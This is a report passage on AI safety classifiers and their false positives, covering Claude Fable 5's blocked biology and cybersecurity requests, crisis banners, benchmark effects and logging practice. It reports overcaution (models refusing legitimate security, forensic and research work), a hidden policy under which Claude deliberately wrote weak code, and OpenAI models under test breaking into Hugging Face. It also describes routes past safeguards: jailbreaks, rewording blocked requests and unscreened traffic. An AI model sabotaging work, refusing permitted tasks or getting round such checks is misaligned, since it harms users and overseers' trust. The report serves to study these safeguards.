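The policy caused an outcry. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised and told *WIRED* that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). It made these safeguards visible and began sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology. Opus 5 has since replaced Opus 4.8 for this purpose.

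Anthropic hid the safeguards because people can probe a visible one by changing a request until it gets through. Immediate feedback also helped the UK testers who found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust before release, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden one could target a narrower set of requests, with very few false positives, and let it release the model sooner.

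But a user who doesn't know about a block can't report it, so outsiders have no good way to check a claim of very few false positives. Hidden interference can also ruin honest work. If Claude deliberately writes weak code for an experiment, the researcher may conclude that the idea failed. Anthropic was right to reverse the policy. It could tell users that a safeguard fired and still limit probing by withholding which words triggered it. Willison, a software developer and blogger, wanted the company to drop this category of refusals altogether.

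### When crisis messages appear

A crisis message differs in purpose from a refusal because it is meant to protect the user. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the US, Samaritans in the UK, and an international directory elsewhere. Claude has a self-harm classifier that triggers a banner. Saltz and Leibowicz report that Gemini redirects high-risk messages to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while ChatGPT may also offer calming exercises.

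They argue that ending the conversation can itself be harmful, because it abandons someone at a dangerous moment. OpenAI has also switched models in these situations, aiming to give the user a better answer. In September 2025 it began routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before answering, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)).

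None of this helps if the system misses the warning signs. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested OpenAI's consumer health service with patient descriptions written by clinicians and recorded when a "Help is available" banner with a link to 988 appeared.

One description was of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions the researchers ran, which varied details such as race and sex. When they added normal laboratory results, the banner never appeared, although the results did not make the patient any safer.

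Only four of 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts triggered the banner. The other ten produced no banner in 160 responses. Six of the 14 mentioned a possible method, which usually signals greater danger, but only one of those six triggered the banner.

Fourteen descriptions are too few to establish that the banner generally appears more often for people at lower risk, but the laboratory results show clearly that it was unreliable. ChatGPT Health still responded to the danger when the banner was missing. With or without the results, it told the 27-year-old to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study's physicians considered acceptable.

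OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design did not reflect how health conversations usually unfold and was "a misleading reflection" of real-world performance. The researchers had made the model choose one of four levels of urgency and had banned clarifying questions.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results partly support that objection, but only for the study's other main finding, that ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. They ran the basic versions of the same four emergency cases on six other models. The error rate was 17% with the original format and 50% when the models answered patient-style messages freely. It fell to 21% when the models had to answer those messages with a single letter. The format clearly affects the score, but a more natural format did not improve the models' scores.

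They did not test ChatGPT Health or its banner. OpenAI's objection doesn't explain why normal laboratory results would make the banner disappear. The extra medical text may have diluted the warning signal, as a long harmless file can when a probe averages its scores.

The text of a chatbot's reply may be incomplete too. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in eight and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in four.

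### Whether people follow the referral

Many people don't contact a helpline after receiving its details. The Dutch suicide prevention helpline offers an anonymous self-test on its website. About 70% of the people who take it score high for suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) tested whether a better message would help people who had severe suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to call. They randomly assigned 1,222 such people to receive either the usual advice or a message that addressed their own reason for not calling, such as believing that their problems weren't serious enough. That message included quotes from counsellors and someone who had sought help.

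Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those with the tailored message used the helpline link, compared with 35.7% of those with the usual advice. The difference was not statistically significant. The tailored message made people say they were slightly more likely to call later, but the researchers couldn't check whether they called.

Both figures are much higher than the usual 10%. The trial ended with two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", so a prominent choice may matter more than the wording around it. The trial didn't test this, and people who volunteer for a study and finish it may be more willing than others to seek help.

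Other evidence is discouraging. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* describes an automated tool for encouraging people to use crisis services. In its follow-up survey, nobody reported using one. The most common reason for not using one, given in 46% of responses, was that it wouldn't help. In a separate daily survey, three people did report using a crisis resource.

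Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to use one. A third had chosen a chatbot because they feared that another person would judge them. The survey recruited only people who had used AI this way, so it doesn't show how common these views are. Only 7.5% of respondents had never turned to a friend, so a crisis message could suggest contacting someone the user trusts as well as a helpline.

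Referral by a person seems to work better, though still not reliably. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* summarises research in which 41.9% of 654 crisis-line callers followed up on a referral to health care. Unlike many chatbot users, these callers had already been willing to phone a stranger.

Clinicians sometimes use a "warm handoff", connecting the patient directly with the next source of care. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that did this for suicidal users. A health service with its own staff can come closer. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes a US telehealth provider that used a keyword filter and a small classifier to find crisis messages from patients, with 98% recall and 66% precision. The typical wait for a crisis specialist to assess a message fell from nine hours to between 8 and 13 minutes.

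About a third of the flagged messages were false positives, but each took a specialist only a few minutes to handle. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would need a far larger staff, and many users would object to a stranger reading their messages. The health app could more realistically offer a button that calls a helpline.

### Verified access for professionals

Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences have different conditions.

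The Cyber Verification Program is for people doing legitimate defensive work that the safeguards affect. It loosens restrictions on certain Opus models, but not on Fable. A security tester who asks Fable for help breaking into a client's website should still expect a switch to Opus 4.8, where verification may get them an answer. According to Anthropic, organisations that already used Opus 4.8 through the programme can also use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions.

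The Life Sciences Verification Program gives organisations that do legitimate research access to Claude's most capable models for internal research and development. Independent scientists have no obvious way to get this access, nor do companies that want to build a public product on it. Anthropic still advises against using Fable for professional biology and drug development, because its classifiers block a large fraction of dual-use questions.

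Applicants have reason to find verification frustrating. It can lag behind new models and doesn't help someone who needs an answer before Anthropic has reviewed their application. Anthropic says it is considering wider access for cyber defence and biology research. For now, it asks users to report legitimate work that its safeguards keep blocking.

### Two templates for the same mistake

Suppose the health app's self-harm screen wrongly flags the parent who asked how much paracetamol is too much for a 12 kg child. A poor template might read:

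> I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Your message violates our policy on self-harm.

The parent has violated nothing but is falsely accused and still doesn't have the dose. Real refusals can also wrongly imply a violation. In the AWS example, the refusal tells the developer that a request "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content", although a block does not prove a violation.

A better template for a British app might read:

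> If someone may already have taken too much, call 111 now, even if they seem well. Call 999 if they are very drowsy or struggling to breathe. Our safety check stopped this question. It sometimes makes mistakes, and you may have done nothing wrong. For a child's dose, check the leaflet for the child's age and the strength of your syrup. A pharmacist or 111 can help. If you are thinking about hurting yourself, you can call Samaritans free at any time on 116 123.

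The message could have come from a worried parent, someone whose child has swallowed half a bottle, or someone planning an overdose. The second template gives each of them something to do, starting with the most urgent case. It states that the check may be wrong, but leaves out the poisonous dose and the words that triggered the block. A template for a weapons screen should also leave out the trigger words, but could name the general subject.

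The parent would probably still find a refusal annoying even if it gave a reason or offered an alternative. In Zheng and colleagues' study, both kinds of refusal scored below 3 out of 7 for helpfulness. For this question, the app should let the evidence gate supply the dose from the leaflet and have the self-harm screen add the Samaritans number below it.

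## False positives and their cost in live products

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented public case of a company knowingly blocking legitimate requests and then trying to block fewer. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, whether or not they looked harmful. Fable 5's classifiers also covered cybersecurity and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers).

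### Why Fable 5 launched with biology blocked

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, gives two reasons for blocking much more. Well-resourced attackers might use the model for dangerous research, and models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. Gene therapies use this kind of virus to deliver treatment, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

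The strict safeguards had some measurable benefit in cybersecurity. According to SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public*, an automated attacker that could go back and retry after each block succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, on mostly simple tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws in only a few hours. It extended the method to some multi-step actions in about two days but didn't complete a full attack. Anthropic's announcement gives no comparable figures for biology.

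Security researchers complained immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. These individual reports don't establish a rate, but they fit Anthropic's warning that harmless requests would sometimes trigger the classifiers.

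The best evidence on health questions comes from Anthropic. When it loosened the biology classifier in August, it said that questions such as how to interpret lab results or understand symptoms should cause far fewer switches to a weaker model. Before then, a patient asking about a blood test would often have got the weaker model's answer.

### Sessions and queries

At launch, Anthropic said its classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session counts once, however many messages it contains. The figure combines all the classifiers and includes both harmful and harmless requests, so it is not a false-positive rate.

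Some reports also give a launch rate of 0.05% of queries, but Anthropic's announcement contains no per-query rate. The number may come from Constitutional Classifiers++, which flagged 0.05% of queries in its December 2025 trial. However, that system screened only for weapons content and ran on an older model's traffic.

The two rates look a hundredfold apart, but both could be true of the same screen because the chance of a trigger grows with the number of queries in a session. If each query has an independent 0.05% chance of triggering a classifier, a session of 10 queries has a 0.5% chance of a trigger, and one of 100 queries has a 4.9% chance. Real triggers cluster in the same conversations, so this calculation overstates the share of sessions affected. A company comparing two products has to check that both vendors report rates for the same unit, such as queries or sessions.

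### What outside testers measured

When Fable's classifiers blocked a question, independent testers had to decide whether to count Opus 4.8's answer or score the block as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, did both.

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers blocked questions | Blocked questions count as failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
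| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The difference between the columns is the share of questions that Fable's classifiers blocked and Opus then answered correctly. That share is 37.6% on GPQA Diamond, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. Fable ranked second on the test by the first method and 94th by the second.

Users of Claude's own apps would hardly have noticed, because the apps fall back to Opus 4.8, which also answers most of these exam questions correctly. A developer who had not set up fallback would have received no answer to more than a third of them.

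When Fable fell back to Opus, Artificial Analysis counted Opus's answers toward Fable's score on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. This happened on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, and Fable still came first. Fallback therefore protected the overall score well, at least on tests where the weaker model is nearly as good.

Results were less reassuring on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks whose outcomes software can check. Fable refused about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so difficulty may explain part of the gap. Fable's combined pass rate was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5. If Opus had taken over on 35% of the scored tasks, the combined rate would have been about 21%, so the evaluators probably counted refusals and takeovers differently.

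Anthropic's new data rules require all traffic on models of this class to be kept for 30 days, partly to find attacks and partly to find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because its private questions would have stayed on Anthropic's systems.

All these results are for the June version of the safeguards. Anthropic suspended access to Fable soon after launch, later restored it, and then changed the biology classifier.

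### How an average hides the cost

Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. That is compatible with a launch rate below 5%, as these invented numbers show.

| Type of session | Share of all sessions | Share that trigger a classifier | Contribution to the average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology and cybersecurity | 4% | 100% | 4.0 points |
| Everything else | 96% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
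| All sessions | 100% | 4.5% | 4.5 points |

In this example, a biologist is blocked every time, while most users rarely are. The average would also fall if more people used Fable to write marketing copy, even with no improvement for the biologist. Similarly, the Vals Index probably moved so little because few of its tasks concern the blocked fields.

A company choosing a model should therefore ask for the block rate on work like its own. Better still, it can run a few hundred of its own past requests through the model and count the blocks.

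### The August rewrite

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that, in the company's own testing, reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Anthropic had consulted internal and external experts on a more detailed constitution, then retrained the classifier on new data.

In a hypothetical example, false positives fall by 85%, but professional researchers may be no better off because their requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

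| Source of the request | Fallbacks before | Fallbacks after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyday health and education | 880 | 30 |
| Professional research | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 |

This would still be a big improvement, since ordinary health questions pose little danger and many people ask them, but a virologist can learn nothing from the headline figure.

The main text of Anthropic's announcement also gives no miss rate for either version of the classifier, though Anthropic checked that the new one would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. A provider can cut fallbacks by 85% simply by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more harmful requests. Anthropic says the classifier got better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, which is plausible after such detailed retraining. To confirm this, outsiders would need the recall of both versions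 on the same test set of harmful requests. Anthropic could publish those two numbers without revealing the questions.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost to defenders

OpenAI made a similar choice in cybersecurity a month after Fable's launch. Its system card for GPT-5.6 reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those on previous models. OpenAI acknowledged that this could inconvenience harmless users, and it added an option in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

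The tenfold figure is hard to interpret. A screen can't catch more than 100% of harmful activity, so if OpenAI had kept the same definition and the traffic had not changed, the older safeguards could have caught at most 10%. Some of the increase probably came from blocking a wider range of requests. "Potentially harmful" may include a lot of dual-use work, such as a company testing its own servers. Without a false-positive rate, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the extra blocking fell on legitimate users.

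A retry button makes each false positive less disruptive, but only if the weaker model can do the job. The user also has to click it, whereas Claude's apps switch models automatically. Some users will prefer the button because they know which model they are choosing, but an automated task running overnight may stop if nobody is there to click it.

False positives can do much more harm during an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), Hugging Face asked its main cloud-hosted model to help investigate, but the model refused the forensic request. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself, and the switch delayed its response. Investigating an intrusion involves reading the attacker's code and commands, so a classifier may have trouble telling the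 investigator from the intruder.

Hugging Face had the skill to switch models quickly, but many companies don't. Bianco, who writes for the security firm Cisco Talos, advises them to monitor refusal rates and arrange a backup before they need one. This advice is sensible even for a company that supports strict safeguards.

Bianco also argues that the safeguards do little to stop attackers, who can choose open-weight models with fewer restrictions. The strength of this argument depends on how far ahead the protected model is. Anthropic said in August that Fable could give a malicious biologist abilities available nowhere else. If so, blocking prevents real harm. But SC Media reported that, before Fable's launch, Anthropic had predicted that other companies might release similarly capable models with fewer protections within six to 12 months. Once they do, each block will prevent less harm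 but hinder legitimate users as much as before. A provider should therefore revisit its safety margin when competitors catch up, as well as when its own classifier improves.

### Contractor traffic with no biology screen

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, disclosed that its classifiers for biological weapons had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. These classifiers had therefore blocked nothing for this large group, while some other users were being blocked too often.

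Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractor chats from May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

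The cause was a software setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both blocking and logging. A classifier that runs without blocking still leaves a record for someone to review. With logging off too, the systems recorded no flags, so Anthropic later had to search the raw transcripts.

Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message that people had sent during those months and marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attack tests, which left 62. This is fairly reassuring, since 62 is very few compared with 133 million exchanges. However, the result depends on how many harmful messages Sonnet 5 missed, and a skilled attacker would have tried to make the conversation look ordinary.

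A classifier's laboratory recall says nothing about traffic that never reaches it. If a product screens 90% of its traffic and the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests, the product catches at most

0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

of harmful requests when they are spread evenly. They may not be. An attacker who discovers the unscreened route will use it every time, and recall for that person is zero.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that people who defeat a classifier may well have gone around it instead of finding a clever prompt. The same report describes a few contractors who obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Anthropic had logs to review and judged the risk to be low. Its main worry was that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. It also revised its February rating of biological risk from "very low" to "low".

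A simple daily test would probably have found the problem much sooner. Engineers can send a harmless message through every route into the model, including internal tools and contractors' accounts. The classifier should always flag this message, so the system alerts someone if no flag appears in the log within a few minutes. Engineers should also compare the number of requests the model answered with the number the classifier scored, since a difference of several million a month would be hard to miss.

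### What to log

The total flag rate is easy to track but can hide serious problems, as with Fable. Suppose the health app records these invented figures for one month.

| Subject | Messages | Flagged by the self-harm screen | Flag rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Children's doses | 2,000 | 160 | 8% |
| Adults' doses | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| Other health questions | 40,000 | 40 | 0.1% |
| All messages | 50,000 | 280 | 0.56% |

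The screen flags one in 12 questions about children's doses, even though the total looks harmless. Staff now need to read some of the flagged questions, because a high rate doesn't prove that the flags are wrong. If they read a random 50 of the 160 flagged questions and find that 47 are ordinary questions from parents, the false-positive rate for this subject is probably about 7.5%. The team should also break the figures down by language and app version, because an update can suddenly change one group's rate.

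Each record should also identify which check fired. On Claude, a classifier block and a refusal by the model both appear as a "refusal", but Anthropic supplies a separate field that names the classifier. A developer who stores only the "refusal" value can't tell whether to change the instructions to the model or report a false positive to Anthropic. After a fallback, the log should also name the model that answered. Testers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had to search a separate event log to find out when Opus had taken over, because the answer didn't mention it.

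Appeals are valuable because a user who reports a mistaken block can explain what the message was for. But the number of appeals is a poor measure of how many mistakes occur. A tired parent is more likely to close the app than fill in a form, while a professional who gets the same block every day has a reason to complain. If users appeal 5 of 160 flags, the other 155 weren't necessarily correct.

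Retries provide more data because users don't have to fill out a form. If 100 parents are refused an answer about a dose and 60 immediately reword the question, the screen is probably blocking something people need. But attackers also reword blocked requests, so the team should read a sample before treating retries as evidence of false positives. The outcome also matters, because a user who gets the dose on the second attempt has lost a minute, while one who gives up after four attempts may guess it.

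Staff should also read a small random sample of messages that the screen let through. Harmful messages are too rare for the sample to give a precise miss rate for something like weapons requests, but it can reveal common failures, such as a phrase for self-harm that the screen doesn't recognise.

Reviewing messages intrudes on users' privacy, particularly in a health app. Anthropic limits this intrusion by deleting data after 30 days in almost all cases and recording every time a person looks at it. The health app could remove names before review and keep only the subject, score and outcome in its long-term records.

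### Testing a correction

Once the team knows what went wrong, it can add corrected examples to the training data or change the rule. It should keep some of the mistaken blocks out of training so that it can test the new screen on them.

The next step is to run the old and new screens on the same past messages. Suppose the old screen flags 500 of 100,000, and the new one flags 100 of those 500 and nothing else. Reviewers need to read only the 400 messages on which the screens disagree. If 396 are legitimate and four are harmful, the new screen unblocks 99 legitimate messages for each harmful one it lets through. By the rule used to set thresholds, the change is worthwhile only if missing a harmful message is less than 99 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one. That could be acceptable for mild insults but would be far too risky for biological weapons.

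This comparison can't find harmful messages that both screens miss, so the team also needs to measure recall on a fixed set of harmful requests before and after the change. It should repeat the jailbreak tests too, because attackers will try to disguise requests as whatever the new rule allows. After Anthropic's August rewrite, for example, attackers had a reason to make a dangerous request look like a question about lab results.

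OpenAI uses past conversations to predict how a new model will behave. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it sampled real GPT-5.5 conversations from users who allowed this use of their data and had Sol write a new final reply to each. Software then labelled the replies. The forecast for sexual content that breaks OpenAI's rules rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while the forecast for bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI tested the method by having GPT-5.5 rewrite replies in its own past conversations, and the resulting rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2.

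These forecasts predict unsafe answers, but a provider could use the same conversations to forecast wrongful blocks. This would be easier for an input screen, since the messages already exist and no model has to write answers. The main weakness is that people change their behaviour when a product changes. Biologists who gave up on Fable in June won't appear in July's conversations, so a test on July's traffic would underestimate how many biologists a better classifier could help.

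The last test therefore has to run in the live product. The health app could give the new screen to 5% of users, compare their flag rates and retries with everyone else's, and keep the old screen ready in case something goes wrong.

### The November 2026 pause

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with very broad filters so that it wouldn't have to hold the model back. In an essay published on November 30, however, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to the essay as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The pause delayed some launches.

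Users of existing models still get false positives. Anthropic tells customers in *Claude Fable 5.2*, its page for a version released earlier in November, that many cybersecurity and biology queries go to less capable models when the safeguards flag them.

The passage that Johnson quotes gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether the classifiers missed too many harmful requests, blocked too many legitimate ones, or both. The reference to more capable models suggests that missed requests were the main concern, since the harm from each one grows with what the model can do. A wider safety margin would catch some of these requests, but not a jailbreak that makes a dangerous request look clearly safe, or traffic that never reaches the classifier.
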